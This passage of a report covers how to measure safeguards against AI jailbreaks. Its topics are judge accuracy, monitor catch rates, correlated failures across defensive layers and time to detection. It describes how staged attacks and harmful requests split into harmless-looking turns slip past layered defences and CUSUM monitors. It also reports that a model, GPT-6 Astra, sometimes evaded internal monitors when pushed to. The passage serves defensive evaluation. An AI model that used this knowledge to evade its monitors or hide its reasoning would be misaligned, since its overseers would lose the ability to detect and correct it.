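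Mu found that the JADES judge performed best on both sets, with accuracies of 92% and 95%. The JADES team built the set of 400, so that set may favour JADES, but JADES also beat JailMeter on JailMeter's own data. JADES breaks a harmful question into parts and scores the answer to each, while StrongREJECT first checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is. The two judges that did noticeably worse in Mu's test rely on a single overall verdict or a short checklist.

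Other comparisons find that language models are erratic judges when given only simple instructions. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares judges on 596 labelled answers. A classifier trained for the task found 97% of the real successes, while three general language models found between 6% and 65%. Superficial changes that left the harmful content intact reversed the general models' verdicts in at least 57% of cases, compared with at most 7% for the classifier. So a red team that changes the style of the model's answers may accidentally change the measured success rate. The classifier had its own weaknesses when attackers could study its inner workings. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) reports F1 scores between 0.07 and 0.58 for plain language-model judges on one benchmark. Its proposed method scored between 0.61 and 0.69, still far from human judgement.

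A judge's error varies from system to system, so it can distort comparisons between systems as well as individual success rates. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that two recent judges differed by about 30% in the success rate they gave for attacks on the same two models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a case in which changing the judge reversed a ranking. A judge based on fixed rules gave an attack a success rate of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. These models are old, but the problem is not specific to them.

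Judging errors distort the catch rate most when real successes are rare. Suppose a model withstands 990 of 1,000 attempts, a catch rate of 99%. JADES wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes on Mu's set of 400, the lowest rate of the six judges. At that rate it would add about 57 false successes to the 10 real ones, and the measured catch rate would be about 93%. The actual error might well be smaller, because plain refusals are easy to recognise. An organiser can avoid most of it by having people check every claimed success, which takes little time when there are only a few dozen. They should also check a random sample of the claimed failures for successes that the judge missed.

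### What developers publish about their monitors

A monitor that works in stages has a catch rate for each stage. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor for cyber misuse. A fast classifier decides whether content concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model decides which category of risk it belongs to and whether the user may see it. As a hypothetical example, if the classifier passed on 95% of harmful content and the reasoning model recognised 90% of what it received, the monitor would catch 85.5%. The system card's description of the monitor gives no catch rate for either stage, so outsiders can't tell whether harmful content is more likely to slip through because the classifier doesn't recognise it as cybersecurity content or because the reasoning model misjudges it.

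In the card's tests on difficult cyber requests, GPT-5.4 itself avoided unsafe answers in 97.8% of cases drawn from real use and 98.7% of synthetic ones. These are not catch rates, because the tests mix prohibited requests with legitimate ones, where there is usually nothing to catch. If half the requests were legitimate and all of those got safe answers, 97.8% overall would mean the model handled only 95.6% of the prohibited ones safely.

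OpenAI reports more about monitors that read a model's chain of thought. It measures the share of bad behaviour that the monitor flags and the share of acceptable behaviour that it doesn't flag, and combines them in one score so that a monitor can't do well by flagging everything. On two groups of tests, GPT-5.4 appeared much harder to monitor than GPT-5. Staff who read the disputed cases concluded that much of the difference probably came from the grading. In one group, the monitor looked for suspicious behaviour in general, but the grader counted only a particular kind of misconduct, so anything else the monitor flagged became a false positive. There were also few cases of real misconduct, which made the catch rate imprecise. OpenAI decided to drop both groups from future system cards until it had repaired them.

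The model under observation can also affect a monitor's catch rate. In OpenAI's tests that pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, the model could sometimes escape the company's internal monitors and was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI takes this as a sign of better behaviour, and its other alignment tests support this. But the number of flags would also halve if Astra misbehaved as often as Sol and the monitor caught half as much of it. To distinguish between these explanations, OpenAI could plant the same known examples of misbehaviour in both models' records and publish the share that the monitor flags for each.

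## Can the layers' figures be combined into one for the whole stack?

The simplest way to combine the layers is to multiply their *pass rates*, the share of attempts reaching each layer that get past it. In the invented exercise, the input classifier passed 30% of the attempts that reached it, the model answered 20% and the output classifier passed 10%. The product, 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1, is 0.006, which matches the six full bypasses in 1,000 attempts. The two figures must match because each rate is measured only on the attempts that earlier layers let through.

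Multiplying the layers' pass rates is riskier when each rate comes from a separate test. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual argument for layers, which assumes that they fail independently. This means that an attempt that has passed one layer is no more likely than any other to pass the next. If that holds, the chance of passing every layer is the product of the separate pass rates.

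This rule fails when layers overlap. In the earlier example of an output classifier tested alone, the two classifiers' separate pass rates were 30% and 3.7%. Multiplying them gives 1.1%, or 11 full bypasses in 1,000 attempts, but 30 attempts got past both because the output classifier did worse on the attempts that the input classifier missed.

The separate pass rates of two layers give only a range for the share of attempts that pass both. That share can't exceed the lower of the two rates. If each layer passes 10% of attempts, the share passing both could be anywhere from zero to 10%.

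### Correlation between two layers

Let *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> be the pass rates of two layers that receive the same attempts. Let *ρ* be the correlation between passing one and passing the other, which is zero if the two are independent and positive if the same attempts tend to pass both. The joint pass rate is exactly

*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *ρ*√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)).

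The first term is the product rule. The second comes from the definition of correlation, which is the joint rate minus the product of the separate rates, all divided by the product of the two standard deviations. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

If both pass rates are 0.1 and *ρ* is 0.3, the joint rate is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.037. In 1,000 attempts, 37 get past both layers, nearly four times the 10 expected if the layers were independent.

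Correlations are hard to compare between pairs of layers because the highest possible value depends on the pass rates. For the two classifiers, with pass rates of 30% and 3.7%, *ρ* is about 0.22 and can be at most 0.30, so the correlation is stronger than it looks. It would reach 0.30 if every attempt that the output classifier misses also got past the input classifier.

The formula also doesn't extend directly to longer stacks. Suppose three layers each pass half of all attempts, and no two of them are correlated. By the product rule, one attempt in eight would pass all three, but the true share could be anything from zero to a quarter, so finding it requires counting the attempts that pass all three.

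### Why layers fail together

*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) applies a lesson from software engineering to this problem. Engineers had asked separate teams to write versions of the same program, hoping the versions would fail independently. If they did, two versions that each failed once in 1,000 uses would fail together only once in a million. In experiments the failures were strongly correlated, although a system with several versions was still much more reliable on average than a single version.

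The explanation they apply to intrusion detectors is that some attacks are hard for every detector. Take two detectors, A and B, and suppose that for any particular attack *x* they fail independently, with probabilities *θ*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) and *θ*<sub>B</sub>(*x*). The chance that both miss the next, unknown attack is

*Q*<sub>A</sub>*Q*<sub>B</sub> + cov(*θ*<sub>A</sub>, *θ*<sub>B</sub>),

where *Q*<sub>A</sub> and *Q*<sub>B</sub> are their average miss rates. The covariance is positive if the attacks that A tends to miss are also those that B tends to miss.

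For example, suppose that a fifth of attacks are sophisticated and each detector misses 42% of those, but only 2% of the rest. Each detector misses 10% of attacks overall, and 0.2 × 0.42² + 0.8 × 0.02², or about 3.6%, get past both. This is close to the 3.7% in the earlier calculation. The detectors fail together because the attacker sometimes sends something that is difficult for both, even though neither detector affects the other.

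The attacker also controls the mix of attacks. If every attack is sophisticated, the two detectors together miss 0.42², or nearly 18%, five times as many as before. A correlation measured on one mix can therefore give a badly wrong joint miss rate for another.

Designers can make the covariance negative by choosing layers with opposite weaknesses, which Littlewood and Strigini call "tailored diversity". Suppose detector A misses 2% of one type of attack and 18% of another, while B has the opposite pattern. If attackers use the two types equally often, each detector misses 10% on average. If the detectors also fail independently within each type, both miss the same attack only 0.36% of the time (0.02 × 0.18), compared with the 1% you get by multiplying their averages.

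For each type of attack, the pair can miss no more than the better detector for that type does, even if their misses are not independent. In this example, the joint miss rate is therefore at most 2% for either type. Using only the two overall averages, evaluators could guarantee only a joint miss rate of at most 10%, which is why Littlewood and Strigini want them to publish results for each type of attack.

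### Joint misses in real tests

In 2013 NSS Labs, a company that tested security products, reported that only 19 of 606 pairs of network defences (3%) detected every exploit in its test. The test used 1,711 exploits and 37 products from 24 vendors, according to SecurityWeek's *Layered Security Approach Still Fails to Block Exploits*. A pair that missed a single exploit counted as a failure, so the 3% is less alarming than it sounds.

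It is more worrying that products miss some of the same exploits. In the company's analysis, Frei (2013) found that significantly more exploits got past several layers than predicted by models that assume independent failures. eWEEK reports that eight exploits got past all nine devices in that year's firewall tests. If the nine had failed independently and each had missed as many as 10% of exploits, a given exploit would have had a one-in-a-billion chance of passing them all.

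A newer paper, *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), measured how well several layers stop AI agents before they take harmful actions, such as deleting a database or publishing a password. One layer checks the text of the action against 174 fixed rules, and the others are language models acting as judges. The results below cover 560 actions that the layers should have blocked.

| Pair of layers | Missed by each alone | Product rule | Missed by both |
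|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |

The rules were less accurate than the second judge, but they complemented the first judge much better. Using judges from different companies did not clearly reduce the overlap. Making a layer more accurate can also fail to improve the stack. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule layer missed fewer actions, but in the leak set of a three-judge stack, every action that had got through before still did.

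These results support combining layers that work in different ways. They don't prove that such layers fail independently, and Yang does not claim that they do. Seven joint misses are compatible with a true joint-miss rate between about 0.5% and 2.6%. On harmful commands collected by another team, where every layer missed most cases, the rules and the judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Nobody adapted the attacks to the layers. An attacker who knew the rules could write actions that matched none of them, leaving only the judge to catch them.

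### Three different measurements

Alotaibi and Ahmed, whose seven safeguards produced several of the catch rates discussed earlier, argue that researchers studying overlapping layers confuse three quantities.

Exercises can measure three different quantities. The first is whether the same requests are vulnerable behind each layer. The attacker targets the layers separately, writing a new prompt for each, and the researchers compare which requests succeeded. The second is whether two layers fail on the same input, which requires giving both an identical prompt. The correlation formula applies only to this second quantity. The third, which matters most to a company, is what an attacker achieves against the full stack.

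A stack's results can differ widely from those of its individual layers. A request may get past a likelihood filter and a guard model when each is tested alone, but only with two different prompts, each of which the other layer would catch. A stack of the two might then stop the request altogether.

When the attacker targeted each layer separately, the attacks on most layers tended to succeed on the same requests, but this does not by itself show that the layers share a weakness. On Vicuna, the correlations for the 15 pairs that exclude the guard model ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the same attack repeatedly against the undefended model, and the correlation between pairs of those runs averaged 0.62.

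Five of the 15 pairs had correlations above 0.62, by at most 0.026. Differences this small are not meaningful, because the undefended comparison varied from 0.56 to 0.66 depending on which two runs were compared. Most of the correlation arose because some requests are easier to get answered than others, and allowing for each request's difficulty removed 71% of it. Littlewood and Strigini describe this effect, which makes a raw correlation between two layers poor evidence that their mechanisms share a flaw.

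The undefended comparison is also essential when two layers receive identical prompts. On 800 shared prompts, the likelihood filter and the early probe had a correlation of 1 because neither blocked anything and both passed on the model's own answers. Each also had a correlation of 1 with having no safeguard at all. Without that comparison, the result could be mistaken for evidence that the two layers shared every weakness.

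### The assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked whole stacks on Vicuna. The prediction in the table below is the share of requests for which separate attacks had succeeded against each layer in the stack. All figures are attack success rates, so lower is better for the defender.

| Stack | Predicted from separate tests | Best single layer | Assembled stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 1.7% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
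| Six layers, without the guard model | 47.3% | 64.7% | 57.3% |
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly statistic | 65% | 72.0% | 72.3% |
| Middle and early probes | 67% | 72.7% | 74.7% |
| Middle probe and refusal prompt | 67% | 73.0% | 75.7% |
| Token-anomaly statistic and perturbation aggregator | 59% | 64.7% | 65.7% |

The six-layer stack beat its best single layer by 7 points instead of the predicted 17. None of the four pairs beat its stronger layer. For the full stack, the differences are too small to distinguish from chance.

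The product rule would have been much further off. Multiplying the attack success rates for the six separate layers gives about 14%, but the measured rate was 57%. One reason is that each layer's rate already includes the model's own refusals, so multiplying the rates counts the same refusals six times.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and result to interactions between the layers. For the pairs, chance variation between attack runs could explain much of it. The attack succeeded on 74% of requests against the undefended model, and two runs had a correlation of 0.62. By the formula above, both runs would succeed on only about 67% of requests. Even with no layers involved, that is seven points below the rate for one run, and it is about as low as the predictions for three of the pairs. Requiring several separate searches to succeed makes a stack look stronger because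 any of them may fail by chance. Whatever the cause of the gap, a company that relied on such a prediction would overestimate its protection.

The pairs didn't beat their stronger members, but this is weaker evidence against layering than it seems. In the separate tests, only the guard model and the perturbation aggregator clearly reduced the success of optimised attacks, and none of the pairs combined these two. The experiment therefore can't show how well two effective but different layers work together.

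Both target models are also small and date from 2023. The prediction was again too low on Llama-2, which refuses more readily. It put the six-layer stack's attack success rate at 1.3%, but the measured rate was 6.3%, compared with 5.3% for the best single layer. The undefended comparison was of little use because its three correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.50. So few attacks succeeded that a handful of requests could change the result. None of the 300 attacks on the full seven-layer stack succeeded.

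A company with a strong modern stack would have the same difficulty. The better its layers are, the fewer joint failures it will see, and the less it can learn about how strongly the layers' failures are correlated.

### Adding or multiplying effort

Effort can also combine across layers in very different ways. In the invented exercise, the three preventive layers took an average of 3.3, 5 and 10 attempts per pass, counting only the attempts that reached each layer. Multiplying these averages gives 167 attempts for a full bypass, while adding them gives about 18.

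| | Multiplying: 167 attempts | Adding: about 18 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| How the attacker works | Must get past every layer in the same attempt | Can work on one layer at a time and see whether it has been passed |
| What failures teach | Nothing, so the chance of success never changes | Which layer still needs a solution |
| What happens after a layer is passed | The next attempt starts from nothing | The attacker keeps a solution that works every time |
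| Whether solutions combine | The attacker has none to combine | They work together without spoiling one another |

The difference grows with every layer. A fourth layer that lets through one attempt in ten would raise the total from 167 to 1,667 if effort multiplies, but only from about 18 to 28 if it adds.

Real attackers may fall between these two cases. If an attacker can reuse a solution for the input classifier but must get past the other two layers by chance on each attempt, they need an average of 3.3 attempts to find that solution and then 50 more, or about 53 in all.

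Shared weaknesses can reduce the effort further. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an attacker who wants to break into several servers. The work grows in proportion to the number of servers if each has its own strong password, but the extra servers add almost no work if one flaw opens all of them. A universal jailbreak that gets past every layer of an AI service has the same effect.

Results from ordinary attacks can therefore be a poor guide to the effort a more methodical attacker would need. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) found that a research pipeline stopped every standard attack on one set of harmful requests, but that attacking its layers in stages succeeded 71% of the time on the same set. The pipeline used open-weight models, so the 71% figure is weak evidence about any commercial service, but multiplying the layers' pass rates under standard attacks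 would not have revealed the weakness.

An exercise can show which calculation is closer to the truth. If testers need only a few attempts for a second full bypass after achieving the first, they are reusing their solutions. If they need about as many as before, each bypass probably still depends on luck. This comparison belongs in the full-stack arm, because solutions found on separate layers may not work together.

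### What one more layer adds

Correlation reduces the value of an extra layer, but the layer still helps if it stops attempts that the others let through. In the example with two 10% pass rates and a correlation of 0.3, the first layer lets 100 of 1,000 attempts through, and the second stops 63 of those. With a correlation of 0.9, the second layer would still stop 9 of them.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that if a system raises the alarm whenever any of its detectors does, adding a detector can only increase the share of attacks the system detects. The same holds for an extra layer that only blocks, as long as attackers don't change their behaviour. It may not hold for a layer that alters requests or answers, since the alteration might help an attack succeed.

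Adding layers can also increase false positives. If six layers each wrongly block 1% of legitimate requests, and do so independently, together they block about 5.9%. If all six wrongly block the same requests, the total stays at 1%. Correlated layers therefore block fewer legitimate requests, but they also stop fewer attacks.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found that a stack can refuse even more harmless requests than it would if its layers refused independently. They gave the seven-layer stack the 100 harmless counterparts of the harmful requests. Tested separately, the layers had refused 60 of these between them, and if their refusals had been independent, the total would have been about 81. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no layer had refused on its own. Two of the layers change how the model produces its answer, and combining them with the others seems to have caused new refusals.

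The extra layers in this stack were not worth adding. The guard model alone held attack success to 3.0% and refused 26% of the harmless requests. Adding the other six layers lowered attack success to 2.3%, a difference that could easily be chance, and more than tripled the refusals of harmless requests. The six layers might be more useful against the second attacking program, which got past the guard model in 19% of attempts and so would leave them more to catch.

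A company considering another layer can make the same comparison before buying it. The company needs to know the share of current full bypasses that the layer would stop and the share of currently answered legitimate requests that it would block. A catch rate from testing the layer alone provides neither figure.

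## How long does a successful bypass go unnoticed?

The invented exercise gave a time to detection of 30 hours for bypass D. The organisers would have got a very different figure if they had stopped the clock at another event. Suppose the full record for bypass D looks like this:

| Event | Time after the full bypass |
|---|---|
| The monitor stores a suspicious score for the conversation | 20 seconds |
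| The monitor raises an alert at the end of its nightly run | 7 hours |
| An analyst opens the alert and confirms the bypass | 30 hours |
| Staff close the account and block the method | 41 hours |

All four times are correct. The monitor's supplier could truthfully advertise detection within 20 seconds, while the company's managers would probably care most about the 41 hours. The report should give 30 hours as the time to detection, because nobody has noticed a bypass until someone reads the alert. The organisers should still log the other times, because each delay has a different remedy. The company could shorten the wait for an alert by running the monitor every hour instead of every night, and shorten the 23 hours between the alert and its confirmation by adding analysts or reducing false alarms.

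In 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) broke into the network of a large federal organisation in a red-team test called SILENTSHIELD. Security software quarantined several of the red team's tools, including one that arrived in the first phishing email, but the security staff did not always read such alerts in their daily work. System administrators noticed odd network behaviour and spent weeks investigating it without the security team's knowledge. Five months into the test, the red team told the security team about the test.

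If detection means the first alert or any employee becoming suspicious, the organisation detected this intrusion. If it means the security team recognising the intrusion, the time to detection is censored at somewhat less than five months, because the red team spent part of the five months getting in. The rules of an exercise should therefore specify who must notice an intrusion for it to count as detected.

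Time to detection should be measured from the start time in the red team's own log. The SILENTSHIELD team changed the timestamps on files, and the organisation's analysts trusted them and misjudged when the breach had happened.

### Averages and missed bypasses

Staff detected four of the six invented bypasses after 2, 5, 9 and 30 hours, and had still not noticed the other two after 14 days. The mean of the four known times is 11.5 hours, but this mean leaves out the two worst cases and can fall when the monitor gets worse. If the monitor had also missed bypass D, which took 30 hours to detect, the mean of the remaining three times would have been about 5.3 hours.

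With a limit of 14 days (336 hours), the restricted mean over all six bypasses is (2 + 5 + 9 + 30 + 336 + 336) / 6, or about 120 hours. This is a fairer summary, but it depends heavily on the limit, because the two bypasses that nobody noticed contribute 94% of the total. With a limit of seven days, the mean falls to about 64 hours.

The median is between 9 and 30 hours, however long the two missed bypasses last. But it would also be the same if staff had found both on the second day, which would have been a much better result for the company.

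It is clearer to report the share of bypasses detected by several fixed times, alongside a survival curve of the share still unnoticed.

| Time since the full bypass | Detected | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0 of 6 | 0% | 0% to 39% |
| 8 hours | 2 of 6 | 33% | 10% to 70% |
| 24 hours | 3 of 6 | 50% | 19% to 81% |
| 7 days | 4 of 6 | 67% | 30% to 90% |
| 14 days | 4 of 6 | 67% | 30% to 90% |

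The organisers should choose these times before the exercise. Otherwise they could report the share detected within 30 hours because that flatters the result. They also need to keep checking for 14 days after the last bypass, or in the final rows they will count some bypasses as missed when staff had only a few days to find them.

The messaging system in Sanders's slides had a requirement of this kind, with shares of 95% and 99%. Verifying such a requirement takes many test attacks. Even if the defenders detect every one in time, 95% confidence requires 59 independent attacks for the 95% share and 299 for the 99% share.

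### Speed and false alarms

A monitor that raises an alert at the first slightly suspicious message is fast but raises many false alarms. One that waits for more evidence raises fewer false alarms but gives an attacker more time. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a standard rule for managing this trade-off. It keeps a running total of the evidence and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

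Each message *i* gets a score *ℓ*<sub>*i*</sub>. This is the logarithm of a ratio, namely how many times more likely such a message is in an attack than in ordinary use. A positive score points towards an attack and a negative one away from it. The running total *G* starts at zero and after each message becomes

*G*<sub>*i*</sub> = max(0, *G*<sub>*i*−1</sub> + *ℓ*<sub>*i*</sub>).

The alarm goes off as soon as *G*<sub>*i*</sub> reaches the threshold *h*. In the following invented conversation, the attack begins at message 4.

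| Message | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −1 | +1 | −2 | +1 | +2 | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Running total | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

With a threshold of 3, the alarm goes off at message 5, the second message of the attack. With a threshold of 5, it goes off at message 8, the fifth of the attack. But if a nurse asks legitimate questions about overdoses and her messages score +1, +2, −1 and −2, the total reaches 3 before falling back to 0, so only the lower threshold produces a false alarm.

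The total can't fall below zero, because otherwise an attacker could chat harmlessly until the total reached −50 and then attack for a long time before it rose to the threshold.

If attack messages score *d* on average, the total takes roughly *h*/*d* messages to reach a threshold of *h*. The five attack messages in the example average 1.2, so the total reaches a threshold of 5 after about four messages. Ordinary messages have to average less than zero so that the total keeps falling back. If the scores are exact natural logarithms and the messages are independent, the average number of ordinary messages before a false alarm is at least *e*<sup>*h*</sup>. Raising the threshold from 5 to 10 then roughly doubles the delay, but it raises this minimum from about 150 messages to about 22,000.

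A lower threshold can slow detection when people have to check the alerts. Suppose analysts can check 200 alerts a day, and a lower threshold raises the number of alerts from 150 to 300 a day. The backlog then grows by 100 a day, and after ten days a new alert waits five days before anyone opens it. Although the monitor flags a bypass a few messages sooner, the analysts confirm it days later.

### When the running total doesn't rise

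CUSUM depends on positive drift, meaning that attack messages score above zero on average. An attacker can undermine it by splitting a prohibited request into parts that each look harmless. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested this kind of attack on six open-weight models, with 1,000 four-turn conversations per model. Earlier work had proposed a monitor that reviews the whole conversation after each turn but had not specified how to add up the evidence, so Pratap and colleagues chose CUSUM.

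| Outcome of the conversation | Conversations | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreak | 2,526 | 306 | 12.1% |
| No jailbreak ("clean") | 3,474 | 523 | 15.1% |

The monitor missed nearly nine out of ten successful jailbreaks and flagged clean conversations slightly more often than it flagged these jailbreaks. Pratap and colleagues conclude that the assumption of positive drift failed. The harmful purpose was visible only in the conversation as a whole, so the scores of individual turns did not tend to push the total upwards.

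The monitor flagged 15.1% of "clean" conversations, but "clean" means only that the attack failed, and apparently all 6,000 conversations were attempted attacks. The 15.1% is therefore not a false-positive rate in the usual sense, because a company that wants to ban attackers would want alerts about failed attempts too. Counted that way, the monitor flagged about 14% of all attacks, which is still poor. Nobody knows how often it would flag ordinary customers, so the figures don't show that innocent users would trigger it more often than attackers.

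The short conversations may also have contributed to the poor result. An attack that scores 0.5 per turn has positive drift, but its total after four turns would be only about 2. Pratap and colleagues infer the lack of drift mainly from the pattern of alarms, which would look similar if the total rose too slowly to reach the threshold before the conversation ended.

The published figures also pool two versions of the monitor, one that scored messages by keywords and one that used a language model. Each ran in half of the conversations. If the successful attacks were evenly divided between the two, the language model caught at most about 24% of those in its half, and it caught that many only if the keyword version caught none.

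The type of attack matters too, as it does for catch rates. The monitor's developers had reported a 93% success rate on their own set of attacks. Pratap and colleagues say the separate steps in those attacks looked more suspicious.

The number of alarms would also have misled an operator about which model was at greater risk. The monitor flagged 27% of conversations with Gemma, where 21% of attacks succeeded, but only 13% of conversations with DeepSeek, where 76% succeeded.

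### Noticing a new method

A monitor can also check a sequence of attack prompts for signs that attackers have switched to a new method. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, using streams of 1,000 attack prompts. The first 500 in each stream came from a known attack method and the rest from one new to the detector. For each prompt, the detector compares the target model's internal activity with the activity recorded for each known method.

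One version, Persist-3, averages the evidence over the last ten prompts. It raises an alarm only if, three times in a row, no single known method explains them well enough. The three overlapping groups cover 12 prompts, so the old method stops affecting the decision once 12 new prompts have arrived. Another detector, SR-DKW, accumulates evidence over the whole stream, as CUSUM does. SR-RAW works like SR-DKW but leaves out a correction for limited calibration data.

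| Detector | Switches detected within 500 prompts | Streams with a false alarm, out of 1,835 without a switch |
|---|---|---|
| Persist-3 | 45.8% | 0 |
| SR-DKW | 64.8% | 0 |
| SR-RAW | 72.0% | 8 |

A longer memory helps because weak evidence can build up. When Qian and colleagues limited SR-DKW to the last ten prompts, its detection rate fell to 37.7%. But a detector that uses every past prompt may still be counting evidence from before the switch. The best of the three detectors missed more than a quarter of the switches within 500 prompts. The rates are also imprecise because the study covered only eleven attack methods, and the interval for Persist-3 runs from about 34% to 63%.

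Detection rates varied widely across the eleven new methods, and had a correlation of 0.98 with the distance between each method and the most similar known one. A detector of this kind will therefore tend to miss variations on familiar attacks. That may do little harm if the other layers already stop the familiar versions, but a small variation could be enough to get an attack past those layers.

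Qian and colleagues also replayed saved streams through two existing safeguards and sent every prompt after an alarm for stricter review. The safeguards then blocked 7 to 10 percentage points more of the successful attacks, assuming that the review always prevents a harmful answer.

These results are hard to convert into a time to detection because an automated attacker might send 12 prompts in a few seconds, while a cautious person might take a week. The streams also contained only attacks, whereas a real service would first have to separate attacks from ordinary traffic, and the new methods that worry a company most are those its other layers don't recognise as attacks.

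### Tests of human defenders

CISA's usual red-team assessment has two phases. The team first tries to stay hidden, then tries to provoke a response. CISA (2023) describes a three-month test in 2022 of a large critical infrastructure operator. The organisation had mature security but detected nothing in either phase.

The team was assigned to get into two sensitive systems and reached neither. A request for a second login factor stopped it at one, and the first phase ended before it could try its plan for the other. By the strict definition there was no full bypass, so this result is not a time to detection of more than three months. The organisation did fail to notice an intruder with extensive access to its network, but for somewhat less than three months.

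After reaching its main objectives, the SILENTSHIELD red team also tried to attract attention by switching to a wider and often less sophisticated range of tools, but nobody in the security team reacted. Earlier, a fault in one tool had sent 8 gigabytes of traffic in a single afternoon, which the organisation's systems did not recognise as unusual. The red team then spent three months working with the defenders. CISA reports measurable improvements in the defenders' response times during this period, but those times can't be compared with the first five months because the defenders now knew the red team was there.

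In a third test, described in CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024), the red team entered another infrastructure organisation through an opening left over from an earlier security test. CISA considered the opening so dangerous that it formally notified the organisation. The defenders started searching only after this notice, and they found much of the team's activity on their Linux systems. They took the affected website off the public internet and declared an incident a week later. Over several weeks they removed the team's access to all but four machines. The two sides eventually agreed that the defenders would watch and report the team's activity but stop blocking it.

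The test gives only a censored observation of how long the defenders would have taken unaided, because that measurement stops on the day of the formal notice. The period after the notice shows how quickly the organisation could find an intruder once it knew where to start.

The defenders found much less on their Windows systems, and they never noticed the red team in an older part of the network that had no monitoring software. A single time to detection for the whole intrusion would hide these gaps. Organisers can instead time detection separately for each machine or account the red team controls, and report when the defenders found the first and the last.

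One event in this test gives an approximate time from full bypass to detection. The red team reached a management server that gave it access to six sensitive systems, and sent proof to its contacts in the organisation. The defenders noticed an administrator's key in use on the server at unusual times, and about a week after the red team sent its proof, the contacts confirmed to them that this activity was part of the test. Detection therefore took about a week at most, though the defenders were probably already searching because of CISA's notice.

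In the second phase the team set off 13 events that ought to have provoked a response. CISA describes the outcome of 12 of them:

| Reaction | Events | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Staff responded | Mapping of user accounts, removal of mock sensitive data, suspicious traffic from a workstation, simulated ransomware | 4 |
| Staff responded to other activity but did not report noticing the event | Scan of the internal network | 1 |
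| An automatic control acted, with no human response reported | Lockout of administrators' accounts, two new local administrator accounts, a well-known malicious file | 4 |
| The relevant alert was switched off | New administrator account for the whole network | 1 |
| No reaction identified | Use of a stolen administrator account on several machines, suspicious traffic from a central server | 2 |

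Automatic controls that remove a file or cancel an account's privileges help, but if nobody investigates, the intruder remains in the network and can try something else. Counting these four events as detections would give eight or nine detections out of 12, although staff responded to only four or five.

After the test revealed the disabled alert, the organisation switched it on. The red team repeated the event, and the alert appeared. Repeating a missed event takes little effort and confirms that a repair works, but it does not measure how soon staff would read the alert on an ordinary day.

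The simulated ransomware appeared on nine users' screens, and two of them reported it. Most of the others seem to have restarted their computers, and one kept closing the program and went on working. If each user independently has a two-in-nine chance of reporting such an event, the chance that at least one of nine reports it is about 90%, compared with 22% if only one machine is affected. The measured time to detection can therefore depend heavily on how many machines the red team affects.

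CISA gives hardly any exact times for these events. For example, it says only that staff cut off the red team's access "hours after" the team had removed the mock data. The red team could not fully see how the organisation responded, and it had no control team inside the organisation to help assess this. Without a control team, an exercise can show whether staff reacted, but it is hard to measure how quickly they did so.

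### Real intrusions

*M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) summarises the real break-ins that Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigated in 2025. Intruders spent a median of 14 days in a network before detection (the "dwell time"), up from 11 days in 2024. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who work in companies' IT departments under false pretences.

Comparing these figures is misleading for several reasons, although they seem to suggest that organisations find most real intruders within two weeks and miss CISA's teams for months.

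Mandiant's figures can include only discovered intrusions, so taking their median is like dropping bypasses E and F from the invented log. If a third of all intrusions were never discovered, the median for all intrusions would be the time by which three-quarters of the discovered ones had been found. If more than half were never discovered, there would be no finite median. A red team knows about all its own intrusions, including those the defenders miss.

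Organisations also have more ways of finding out about a real intrusion than about an exercise. In Mandiant's cases, the organisation found the first evidence itself 52% of the time, heard from an outsider 34% of the time and heard from the attackers 14% of the time. Attackers announced themselves in 44% of ransomware cases, because victims have to know about the attack before they will pay. Red teams don't send ransom notes, and few exercises include a warning from the police or another company. An exercise therefore mostly tests whether the organisation can notice an intrusion itself, which is how only about half of the real ones were discovered.

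CISA's teams imitate sophisticated attackers who want to stay hidden, so Mandiant's median of 122 days for espionage is a better comparison than its overall median of 14. If half of such intrusions last longer than 122 days, more than half of all three-month tests should end without a detection, even in organisations that are no worse at detection than the typical victim. CISA's results are roughly what one would expect from Mandiant's figures, but three tests are too few to support a stronger conclusion.

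Investigators of real intrusions also have to work out when the intrusion began, which a red team can look up in its own records. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) reports dwell times of nearly 400 days for attacks that used a particular piece of hidden software, whereas companies commonly delete their logs after 90 days. If the evidence of the first entry is gone, investigators may date the intrusion too late and underestimate the dwell time.

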